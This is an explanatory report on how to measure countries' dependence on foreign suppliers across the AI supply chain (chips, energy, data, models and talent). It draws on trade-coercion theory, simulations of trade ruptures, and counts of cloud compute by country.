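# Measuring national dependence across chips, energy, data, models and talent

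## What does it mean for a country to depend on others for AI?

National dependence in artificial intelligence (AI) is a country's reliance on inputs to AI that people or governments outside the country control. These inputs form the AI supply chain, which covers everything needed to build and run an AI system. It has five main layers: chips and data centres, energy, data, models, and talent. Almost every country buys from abroad in at least one of them. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them. China has firms at every layer, but its chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced Dutch machines. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need but imports AI processors. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has capital and energy for data centres but fills them with American equipment. The United Kingdom has many AI researchers but, as Tanner, Kerry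 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, it relies on foreign firms for chips, cloud services and the most capable models.

Dependence on other countries for AI became a foreign policy issue after the United States began requiring licences in 2022 for sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls showed other governments that a supplier's home country could cut off their supply too.

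Dividing the AI supply chain into five layers is a convenience, and finer divisions exist. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey, splits the same chain into 14 layers and 137 elements.

### From the chip to the answer

Suppose a doctor at a hospital in Manchester asks an AI assistant to summarise a patient's notes and gets a summary a few seconds later. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that predicts text using billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run enormous quantities of text through it, measure how badly it predicts each next word, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

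Running the finished model is a separate job called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to work out the answer piece by piece. One request takes little compute (processing capacity), but requests from millions of users take a great deal. A country that loses its supply of training chips keeps the models it already has, but its next model arrives late or not at all. If the computers that run the hospital's assistant stop, however, the assistant stops working immediately.

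Those computers use accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI needs. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) estimated that the American company Nvidia had around 80% of the world market. Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Dale found that only ASML of the Netherlands supplies the machines for the finest patterns, and ASML uses American components. A government can therefore block a chip at the design firm, at the factory, or at the maker of the factory's machines. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US controls on Nvidia chips. Chips already in a country keep working after a ban, so the damage builds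 slowly as demand grows and equipment wears out.

The Manchester hospital almost certainly rents time on accelerators from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to computers in its data centres over the internet. Three American firms, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, held about 65% of the world cloud market in 2024, according to Dale's figures. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, which cuts off access immediately.

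Data centres need large amounts of electricity around the clock. A foreign state can withhold gas for power stations, electricity imported by cable, or equipment such as transformers. But many power shortages have domestic causes. Tanner and colleagues list slow permits, congested grids and local opposition among the obstacles in established markets, and any of these can stop a project without action by a foreign government.

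Developers need text, images and recordings to train a model, and the hospital needs its own records for the assistant to summarise. A platform that owns a large collection can refuse to license it, and a state can forbid its export, but data that a developer has already copied is much harder to take back. Even without foreign restrictions, a country may lack data because little of it was ever produced. A small language community, for example, produces less text than English speakers do.

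The hospital can use the trained model in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and the doctor's request and the answer travel over the internet. The provider can end the service, as Anthropic did with models it withdrew in June 2026. It can also change the model, raise the price or keep a record of requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Nobody can recall a copy already on a hospital's server, but the hospital still needs accelerators, power and staff to run it, and the developer can stop publishing newer versions. Open weights rarely come with the training data, so users can adapt the model but usually can't rebuild it from scratch.

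Every step requires people who know how to do it. Another country can attract them with higher pay and better access to compute. Tanner and colleagues name both as reasons AI researchers are concentrated in a few institutions. A government can also refuse visas or restrict its own citizens' work abroad. A country usually loses these people gradually, and may notice only when it can't find anyone to lead a project.

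### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The hospital relies on foreigners at nearly every step, but a list of foreign suppliers does not show how much harm a cut-off would do. The usual terms for discussing that harm come from international relations. *Power and Interdependence* (Keohane and Nye 2012, first published in 1977) defines dependence as "a state of being determined or significantly affected by external forces". By this definition, a country depends more on a supply when losing it would do more harm, so a country that imports all its oil depends on that oil more than it would on furs and perfume of equal value.

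They then separate two kinds of harm. Sensitivity is how much harm a change abroad does, and how quickly, while a country keeps its existing policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has adapted its policies. Two people who take the same train to work are equally sensitive to a strike, but the one who owns a car is less vulnerable.

In an example from Keohane and Nye, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hurts both, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye would not infer that it was vulnerable without knowing how much time and money substitutes would take. They also describe a case in which country A suffers more than country B at first, then changes its policy and soon bears almost no cost, while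 B's costs continue.

For AI, the distinction depends on the substitute, the best alternative a country could use if its main supplier stopped. Two health services might buy the same American hosted model, but only the first has tested an open-weight model on domestic machines and trained its staff to use it. A count of foreign suppliers in daily use would give both the same score, even though only the second would face months without the service if the supplier stopped.

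Keohane and Nye base their account of power on this. When two states depend on each other unequally, the one that would lose less from a break can threaten it. This gives it leverage, the ability to change another state's conduct by offering or withholding something. They use the American grain trade with the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1975 as an example. The United States was sensitive to the trade because its prices rose sharply when the Soviet Union bought grain. But it could store its grain or send it elsewhere, whereas the Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye also note limits to this advantage. A weaker state may be more willing to suffer, and pressure can provoke something worse, as when Japan answered the American embargo of 1940–41 by attacking Pearl Harbor.

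### Chokepoints and panopticons

In much of the AI supply chain, many countries rely on the same few firms, unlike the two-country trade that grain and oil suggest. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied networks of this kind and asked what a state gains when it has authority over the busiest points, or hubs. They argue that hubs arise for commercial reasons. Newcomers join the network that already has the most members, large operators have lower costs, and central firms learn more from the traffic they handle. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions, began in 1973 as a cooperative for convenience. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it could hardly do business abroad.

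Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it. The panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through it, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and its own laws and agencies must let it act. A state can have jurisdiction but lack the institutions to use both effects. Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. In the case of the internet, they judged that the United States could collect information from its companies but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other states out.

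Farrell and Newman's evidence is two detailed histories, one of financial messaging and one of the internet, which they call a plausibility probe. They mention chips only in passing, but their theory still fits parts of the AI supply chain. ASML's lithography machines are a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that one state can block it, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocks exports of the most advanced ones to China. A cloud provider is closer to a panopticon, a hub that a state can use to monitor others, because it knows who is renting accelerators and how many. The theory fits other layers badly. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network, which covers much of the fuel for power stations, and an open-weight model running on a user's own machine doesn't pass through a hub.

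### What counts as control

To apply the condition about jurisdiction, we need to know which state controls a particular data centre or model, and the obvious tests give different answers. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an essay by Juan Pava and colleagues at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, sets out three readings of control over compute, based on where the data centre is, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the company that supplied the chips. A further reading is based on whose law binds the supplier.

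Under a 2024 agreement that Tanner and colleagues describe, G42, the UAE's state-aligned AI group, owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft runs the cloud services and handles compliance under an assurance agreement between the UAE and US governments. The facilities are Emirati by location and ownership but largely American by the origin of the technology and the law that binds the operator.

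Domestic servers give a country less protection than they seem to if a foreign company runs them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Lynch describes governments that build domestic clouds or buy locally controlled ones to reduce that exposure. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably take as an admission that such an order could come. Microsoft also lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which guards against surveillance but would not keep the service running.

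Ownership can also be misleading. Liu and Turobov linked nine positions in the supply chain to companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one to production there. For Vietnam, they linked one position to its own firms and four to production on its territory. They conclude that neither headquarters nor production location alone establishes government control.

The last test is the most useful for identifying who could cut a country off. The controlling jurisdiction is the state whose law can order a supplier to stop, wherever the equipment or service is located. A supplier can have more than one. For example, ASML is subject to Dutch law, and the United States also has legal power over it because its machines contain American components. Location still matters for other purposes, because a government can inspect, tax or, in an emergency, seize what is on its territory.

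### Sovereign AI and its limits

Governments that want more control over some part of the AI supply chain usually call their goal sovereign AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea partly to a 2010 Chinese government white paper on the internet, which asserted state authority over information within the country's borders. The current phrase owes much to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, such projects now bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

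Definitions of AI sovereignty vary widely. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law with enough independence in data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls. It distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which concerns legal authority over personal and government data, and from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where services run and who has access. Pava and colleagues contrast a hard version, in which every component is domestic, with a soft one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its foreign dependencies. They think the hard version is out of reach for most countries and the soft one can create a false sense of security. The vagueness is useful to governments, which, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, invoke sovereignty to justify public spending, regulation and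 positions in geopolitical disputes, often without a concrete plan for achieving it.

States give competing reasons for wanting to depend less on others for AI. The most common is national security, since governments do not want a foreign power to be able to read their military data or switch off a system that runs their electricity grid. Others want the jobs and profits, or fear paying foreign firms indefinitely. Chile and Taiwan have put money into models that reflect their own languages and culture. According to Pava and colleagues, France and Brazil have concentrated on the capacity to regulate. Tanner and colleagues add that some governments hope for a stronger voice in international negotiations over AI, and warn that some invoke sovereignty to justify expanding surveillance and censorship.

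A policy that serves one of these aims can damage another. A law that keeps all data within the country may help regulators but hinder researchers. The aim also determines which dependencies matter. A Korean-language model running on American chips can fully meet a cultural aim while contributing almost nothing to a security aim.

Complete self-sufficiency is impractical whatever a country's aim. Tanner and colleagues call it "structurally infeasible for almost any country" because chips and frontier models benefit from enormous scale, research crosses borders, and different countries control critical points in the supply chain. The Brookings Institution, which published their report, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which gain when countries keep buying from them. Dale, who works at a language technology group in Sydney and doesn't have that connection,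 reaches a similar view about chips. China may be an exception. Dale considers it arguably the only fully sovereign country on a strict reading because it has domestic firms at every layer, including lithography, where it trails ASML. The United States has no maker of complete lithography machines, but Dale counts it as sovereign in practice because of its influence over the companies it needs.

The remaining countries can choose which dependencies to reduce. An essay from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, calls the result "partial sovereignty" and treats it as a spectrum. A country controls some layers, or weaker substitutes for them, while other layers stay foreign. Buying systems marketed as sovereign may not move a country far along that spectrum. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes American export packages that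 let the partner government configure a system and set the rules for its use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control. South Korea has gone further than most, with its own memory-chip industry and five state-selected teams building national models, but one of its largest planned data centres, at Ulsan, is a joint project with Amazon Web Services.

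## How can dependence be turned into a number?

The simplest measure is import share, the proportion of an input that a country buys from abroad. It is easy to calculate from customs records, and a country that makes most of an input at home is usually less vulnerable to foreign suppliers. But import share doesn't account for the number of suppliers or the importance of the input. A country that imports all its accelerators has an import share of 100% whether it buys from one supplier or ten. It may also import all its vanilla, which few people would call a strategic weakness.

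### Hirschman's index

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces the academic study of economic coercion largely to this book. Like Keohane and Nye later, Hirschman argued that unequal dependence gives one side power, even when trade benefits both. He thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and he designed an index to measure how concentrated their trade was.

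One way to score dependence is to take each supplier country's share of the total, square the shares, add them up and take the square root. A country that buys 80% of its accelerators from one supplier and 10% from each of two others scores √(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.81. A country that splits its purchases 40%, 30% and 30% scores about 0.58. The maximum score is 1, when a country buys everything from one supplier. Squaring gives larger suppliers more weight, so the largest supplier affects the score most.

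Economists now usually leave out the square root and call the result the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They mostly use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2020), the economist Gideon Rosenbluth admitted in 1961 that his own work was probably why people credited the index to Orris Herfindahl, although Hirschman had proposed it first.

The index improves on the import share, but it can still understate dependence. The country that scores 0.58 might buy from an American, a Taiwanese and a South Korean firm whose chips all rely on American technology. If one US government order could stop all three from selling to it, the country in effect has a single supplier, and its score should be 1.

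A high score can also be harmless. Tera Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, gives the example of Madagascar, which grows about 80% of the world's natural vanilla. A country that bought 80% of its vanilla from Madagascar would score at least 0.8. If Madagascar stopped exporting, food companies would use synthetic vanillin, which already provides most of the vanilla flavour people eat. To distinguish dependence on vanilla from dependence on accelerators, we need to estimate what the country would lose if the supply stopped.

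### What a cut-off would cost

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures dependence by the profits firms would lose if a dominant state cut them off. In its model, the state threatens to cut off firms in another country unless they meet a demand. Firms that comply keep all their inputs, while firms that refuse lose the inputs the state controls and have to manage with whatever else they can buy. The state's power over the country is the natural logarithm of the firms' profits with all their inputs, minus the natural logarithm of their profits after the cut-off. A difference of 0.1 means that refusing costs them about 10% of their profits. This loss also caps what the state can demand, because firms would refuse anything that cost them more.

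The profits depend on how much the firms' costs rise when a supplier disappears. Suppose a country buys a bundle of similar products, such as accelerators, from several suppliers. One supplier accounts for a share s of the spending. The elasticity of substitution, e, describes how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If e is 5, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to another's reduces relative purchases from it by about 5%. In the standard model of this kind of purchase, the cost of the bundle raised to the power 1 − e is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing the supplier with share s leaves 1 − s of the sum. The cost of the bundle therefore multiplies by

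(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

| Share of the supplier that disappears | Cost multiplies by (e = 5) | Cost multiplies by (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 |

When e is 5, reducing a supplier's share from 95% to 85% lowers the cost of losing that supplier by more than reducing it from 85% to 50%. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a modest alternative can remove much of a dominant state's power, which is one reason they think such a state can gain by limiting its own coercion. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western countries sanctioned it in 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a fairly muted effect. Russia was also earning a great deal from oil and gas at the time, so we can't tell from this case how much the payment systems contributed.

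The result depends heavily on substitutability, as the column for e = 2 shows. If a country loses a supplier with an 85% share, its costs are 1.6 times as high when substitution is assumed to be easier and nearly seven times as high when it is assumed to be harder.

A country can also switch to its own producers, and the input may be only a small part of what its firms buy. To allow for both, Clayton and colleagues repeat the calculation at several levels, starting with the foreign suppliers of one input and ending with everything firms buy. The steps below split their single expression by level. Each letter from f to t is the cost after the cut-off divided by the cost before it.

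| Level | Formula | What the new symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign versions of one input | f = (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)) | ω is the share of foreign spending on the input that the dominant state controls. σ is the elasticity of substitution between different foreign countries' versions. |
| Foreign and domestic versions | h = (1 − ΩR + ΩR × f^(1 − ς))^(1/(1 − ς)) | ΩR is the share of spending on the input that goes abroad. ς is the elasticity of substitution between domestic and foreign versions. |
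| All inputs in a sector | k = (Σ ΩJ × h^(1 − ρ))^(1/(1 − ρ)) | ΩJ is each input's share of the sector's spending. ρ is the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Σ means adding up over all of them. |
| All sectors | t = (Σ ΩG × k^(1 − ϱ))^(1/(1 − ϱ)) | ΩG is each sector's share of total spending. ϱ is the elasticity of substitution between sectors, which are finance and everything else. |
| Profits | Power = β/(1 − β) × log t | β describes how output grows with inputs. At 0.8, the value they use, a 1% rise in costs reduces profits by about 4%. |

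The top line is the accelerator formula with ω in place of s and σ in place of e. For their main estimates, Clayton and colleagues set ϱ to 1 and treat everything outside finance as one input, so ρ drops out.

In a hypothetical country, firms spend 5% of their budget on an input. Half of that money goes abroad, and a dominant state controls 90% of the foreign half. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 and a ς of 3 for ordinary goods. With those values, a cut-off raises the cost of the input by about 20% and reduces profits by about 3.5%. For financial services, where alternatives are harder to find, they use 1.78 and 0.89. The same cut-off then makes the input almost five times as expensive and reduces profits by about 27%. Profits are only part of national income, so the loss to the whole economy would be smaller.

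They applied the formula to 2019 trade data and found that almost all of China's power over other countries came from goods, while finance was an important source of American power. They calculated each state's power both alone and with its allies. The American coalition includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in many countries it controls more than 80% or 90% of foreign financial services. For AI chips, the coalition figure is more realistic because American, Taiwanese and Dutch firms each control a step in making them. But that figure overstates American power if an ally refuses to join in.

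Economists usually estimate elasticities from how purchases shift when relative prices change, for example after a tariff. Even for ordinary trade, Clayton and colleagues call the elasticity "notoriously difficult" to estimate. There is much less evidence for accelerators, because one company has most of the market and its products change every year or two. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that Nvidia also combines its chips with widely used software. A buyer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite programs, a cost that neither chip's price includes. Two American frontier models may be close substitutes, but a high elasticity between them would not help a country that lost access to both under a single order.

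### Simulating 3,160 trade ruptures

Clayton and colleagues assume that firms have had time to find the best available replacements. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) instead simulates the short run, when prices have not yet adjusted and buyers compete for the remaining supply.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil started from the OECD's input–output table for 2022, which estimates what 50 industries in each of 80 economies buy from one another. For each of the 3,160 pairs of economies, they cut trade in both directions but assumed that 10% of it would still get through. Buyers then look for the missing input among their other suppliers, and sellers look for new customers among their existing ones, but 30% of the displaced trade is not replaced. A factory that is short of one input can't easily make up for it with more of another, so it produces less and its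 own customers run short. The model repeats this calculation until the shortages stop spreading. Each country's loss is the percentage fall in its economic activity.

In the median pair, one country lost 4.4 times as large a share of its activity as the other. Only about one pair in seven was close to balanced, meaning the worse-affected country's percentage loss was no more than 60% of the sum of the two countries' percentage losses. The United States lost less than its partner in all 79 of its relationships, and China in 78.

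| Trade cut between | Loss to the first country | Loss to the second country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and the United States | 3.26% | 0.20% | about 16 |
| UAE and China | 4.29% | 0.38% | about 11 |
| United Kingdom and the United States | 2.41% | 0.26% | about 9 |
| South Korea and China | 5.55% | 0.86% | about 6 |
| China and the United States | 1.37% | 0.56% | about 2.4 |

Size explains most of this. The same loss in dollars is a smaller fraction of a larger economy, and the larger economy was the stronger side in 94% of pairs. When two economies are similar in size, what a country buys can matter more. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but its factories can't run without the fuel and ores it buys from Australia. Each dollar of this trade lost would reduce activity by about $4.60 in South Korea and about $1.70 in Australia. In a break, South Korea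 would lose 1.2% of its activity and Australia 0.8%. Trade surpluses made little difference, as the country with the surplus was the stronger side in only 54% of pairs.

The size of each loss depends on the assumption that 30% of the displaced trade finds no replacement. If the true figure were 15%, the losses would be roughly half as large. The ratios are much less sensitive to this assumption, because changing it affects both countries in about the same way. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil tried 13 combinations of assumptions, the stronger side stayed the same in at least 99% of pairs.

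They also tested the model on 36 decisions to impose sanctions between 1998 and 2022, using the trade table for each date. The side that imposed the sanctions was the stronger one in 32 cases. In nine cases of retaliation, the retaliating side was the stronger one only three times, which makes sense if states retaliate because a stronger one has already acted. The United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions and are stronger than almost everyone, so those cases were nearly certain to fit. The test could easily have failed for the other governments, but they were the stronger side in 16 of the other 19 decisions.

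A record of sanctions still leaves out the most powerful threats because, as Clayton and colleagues point out, the target gives in before sanctions are imposed. They have tried to find such threats by using language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for discussion of measures that governments have threatened but not yet taken. They found that Chinese firms responded to American export controls on semiconductors by increasing research and development at home.

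### Dependence and risk

The amount a country buys from a supplier can be a poor measure of how much it risks by depending on that supplier. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) explains why this can happen when industries supply one another. Losing an input does more damage if the industries that use it supply many others. The state that imposes the sanction also keeps producing and sells its output elsewhere, which can reduce the damage. If a country loses its coal imports, for example, more coal may reach a foreign steelmaker that supplies the same country, and the country may end up with more steel.

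Veetil simulated 3,555 cases in which one industry in one foreign country stopped selling to Indian industry, and 79 in which a whole country did so. Among countries, China posed the greatest danger, about twice that of the second-ranked UAE. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia followed. The most damaging single industries were oil and gas in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, then Australian coal and Chinese chemicals. Ten of the 3,555 foreign industries accounted for about a third of India's total vulnerability, so a government could concentrate on those few.

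That list would need updating because Veetil used the OECD table for 2005, before the large cloud providers existed. Veetil also describes the results as rough approximations. They are more useful for showing how a few inputs can account for most of the danger than for identifying India's main risks in 2026.

Veetil uses "risk" to mean the size of the damage. A government deciding how much to spend also has to judge how likely a cut-off is. Allas compares national control to an insurance policy, whose value depends on both the probability of an event and the damage it would do. Britain's F-35 fighter jets rely on American software updates and spare parts, and a British government might accept this dependence because the United States is a close ally. Unlike an insurance policy, a domestic industry can also be useful when nothing goes wrong, because of the skills it creates.

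### Why trade tables are too coarse for AI

The OECD table groups accelerators with other computers and electronics in one industry. Bhattathiripad and Veetil treat everything a buyer gets from one industry as interchangeable, so in their simulation a data centre that loses its accelerators can replace them with laptops. Suppose a country's firms spend $20 billion a year on foreign electronics, including $1 billion on accelerators from a single supplier. Losing that supplier reduces their electronics imports by 5%, which looks like a small shock even if the country can't build another AI data centre.

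Clayton and colleagues also acknowledge that broad categories may hide narrow inputs that China controls, such as rare earths used in making chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* reports a similar warning from OECD analysts that overall market shares can understate dependence on particular inputs that are hard to replace.

Finer categories would help with chips, but they would leave other gaps. A trade table records where a product comes from, which may not be the country whose law governs the seller. An Nvidia chip made by TSMC can count as a Taiwanese export. When a British hospital pays the British subsidiary of an American cloud company, the payment can look like domestic spending. Subscriptions to hosted models are counted within the much larger category of information services. If households rather than businesses pay for them, Bhattathiripad and Veetil's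 simulation counts almost no loss to the country that loses access. An open-weight model is free to download, so it may not appear in the table.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) builds a supplier network from links between companies found in public sources, starting with the developers of large AI models. It ranks the companies with SpringRank, an algorithm that uses the direction of the links to work out who is upstream of whom. TSMC, Broadcom and several data-centre operators ranked near the upstream end, and governments and corporate customers near the downstream end. When the researchers counted only links that involved models, Together AI, Amazon and Nvidia were among the companies furthest upstream. They warn that their network is incomplete and that this skews every ranking. Even a complete network of this kind would not show how long a customer would need to replace TSMC.

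### Four measures for every layer

Four measures can describe dependence on chips, electricity, data, models or skilled people without a trade table. Each measure has to refer to a particular input and use, because the same hosted model may be essential to one ministry and a convenience to another.

**Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction** is the proportion of a country's current use that a given state could stop by issuing orders under its own law. A supplier that answers to two governments counts in full for both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. ASML's machines, for example, count toward both the Dutch and the American share. The unit should match what the country uses, which for accelerators means computing capacity rather than the number of chips. Counting by brand or by cloud provider can be badly misleading. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an export control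 on frontier models that cut off businesses on several major cloud platforms at the same time. The control applied to the company that supplied the models, so using a different cloud provider gave no protection.

The **best substitute** is the best alternative that the same state could not also cut off. A useful description includes how well it does the job, how much of it is available and what it costs. Economists summarise the same information as an elasticity of substitution. When an input has three or four possible suppliers, testing the alternatives directly is more practical than estimating an elasticity. For example, a hospital can test an open-weight model on the notes its usual assistant summarises.

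Allas argues that alarm about dependence is often overdone because some alternative almost always exists. Part of the evidence is a McKinsey finding, reported by Fortune (2023), that about 40% of global goods trade is concentrated, meaning that the importing country gets a good from three or fewer others. In three quarters of that trade, other suppliers exist but importers have chosen not to use them. When no other supplier is available, Allas writes, a country can use a similar product, such as synthetic vanillin, make the same thing by a different process, or go back to older technology, such as paper maps when satellite navigation fails. As a last resort, it can rebuild the industry at home.

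The argument is a good reason not to treat a high import share as proof of vulnerability, but it is weaker for the most advanced parts of the AI supply chain. McKinsey describes the remaining quarter of concentrated trade, which makes up 10% of world goods trade by value, as trade in which three or fewer economies provide at least 90% of exports. The most advanced chips and lithography machines have even fewer suppliers than that. Allas also accepts that every alternative sacrifices some money, quality or time. A hospital could go back to writing its own summaries tomorrow, while building a domestic chip industry would take many years. Both count as alternatives, so it matters how good an alternative is and how soon it would be ready.

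**Time to loss** is how long after a cut-off the damage begins. It may be minutes for a hosted model, but it can be years for equipment the country already owns, such as accelerators, and the loss may come gradually. The British government says the F-35 has no off switch, but Allas notes that the aircraft would become less capable over time without American support.

**Replacement time** is how long it takes to restore a comparable supply from elsewhere. It can be much longer than the time needed to start using a substitute, because the substitute may be worse. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2026), a study of how well European NATO members could keep their armed forces supplied in a crisis, distinguishes limits on stocks from limits on flows. A country with full warehouses and slow factories looks safe at the start of a crisis and struggles later, while one with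 small stocks and fast factories struggles immediately and then recovers.

A cut-off causes a shortage when the replacement time is longer than the time to loss. If a country has enough accelerators for two years but needs five years to find a comparable supply, it has to rely on its best substitute for three years. If it could find a new supply in 18 months, the cut-off would cost money but cause no shortage. A stockpile lengthens the time to loss, and a contract with a second supplier shortens the replacement time.

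Consider the Manchester hospital again. Suppose it uses an American hosted model, and the British government has bought American accelerators for a public data centre. Plausible answers for the two might look like this:

| Measure | Hosted American model | American accelerators already in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | 100% United States | 100% United States |
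| Best substitute | An open-weight model on British machines, good enough for routine summaries | Older chips, which are slower and use more electricity |
| Time to loss | Minutes | Years, as demand grows and chips fail |
| Replacement time | Months, if a comparable model exists outside the United States | Years, if another country can supply comparable chips |

The import share is 100% and Hirschman's index is 1 in both columns. Combining the four answers into a composite score would also hide that the hospital needs a tested backup model today, while the government has several years to look for another source of chips.

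## How dependent are countries on foreign chips and data centres?

To apply the four measures to chips and data centres, we first need to know what each country has and who could take it away. The three tests of control that Pava and colleagues describe (location, owner and chip supplier) give a first answer. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) treats them as three levels of one measure and compares countries on each.

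### Location, ownership and chips

Nobody publishes a full list of the world's AI data centres, so Hawkins and colleagues counted cloud regions. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres that a provider sells as one location. Providers' websites show which chips customers can rent in each region. The count covers nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

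ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a news article on the study, reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions offered accelerators, and that these regions were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training models, and the other nine had chips suited only to running them. Brazil was the only country in South America with accelerators, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

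Far fewer countries qualify if the data centres must also be domestically owned. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by one of their own companies. Almost none would qualify if the chips also had to be domestic, because most of the accelerators came from Nvidia.

The United Kingdom does well only on location. In an earlier count, from October 2023, it had two cloud regions with chips good enough for training. It scores zero on ownership because none of the nine providers is British, and zero on chips because those regions rented out Nvidia processors. Smaller British cloud companies fall outside the count and may add some domestic capacity.

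The earlier count comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), which recorded the Nvidia chips that the six American and Chinese providers offered in each region. It placed the United States, China and 15 other countries in a "Compute North" because they had the H100 of 2022 or the A100 of 2020, the chips most useful for training. Thirteen countries with only the V100 of 2017 formed a "Compute South", which could run models but would struggle to train them. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in the public cloud.

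| Country, October 2023 | Cloud regions | Regions with Nvidia AI chips | Regions with A100 | Regions with H100 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 | North |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 | North |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | North |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | North |
| UAE | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |

The researchers also interviewed ten experts, who explained why the best chips clustered in the United States. Few customers train large models, so providers benefit more from a few very large sites than from many small ones, and developers abroad can send training jobs to those sites with little loss. Services such as voice assistants need servers near their users to answer quickly, so the older chips that run them are spread more evenly around the world.

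The groups are now mostly of historical interest, since the H100 is two generations old and the UAE no longer belongs in the "desert" group. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, now uses the same method to track AI compute in *The geography of AI compute*. Its main weakness is that a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, and cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. The 2023 census counted more AI regions in China than in the United States, and the 2025 study counted 27 in the European Union and 26 in the United States. Region counts show which governments have AI data centres within reach of their own inspectors, but little about how much computing those data centres can do.

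### Who has the computing power

To compare quantities, analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, then add up the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Many writers say that 90% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with that figure. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, splits it into 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Both rely on a 2025 dataset of individual AI supercomputers from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

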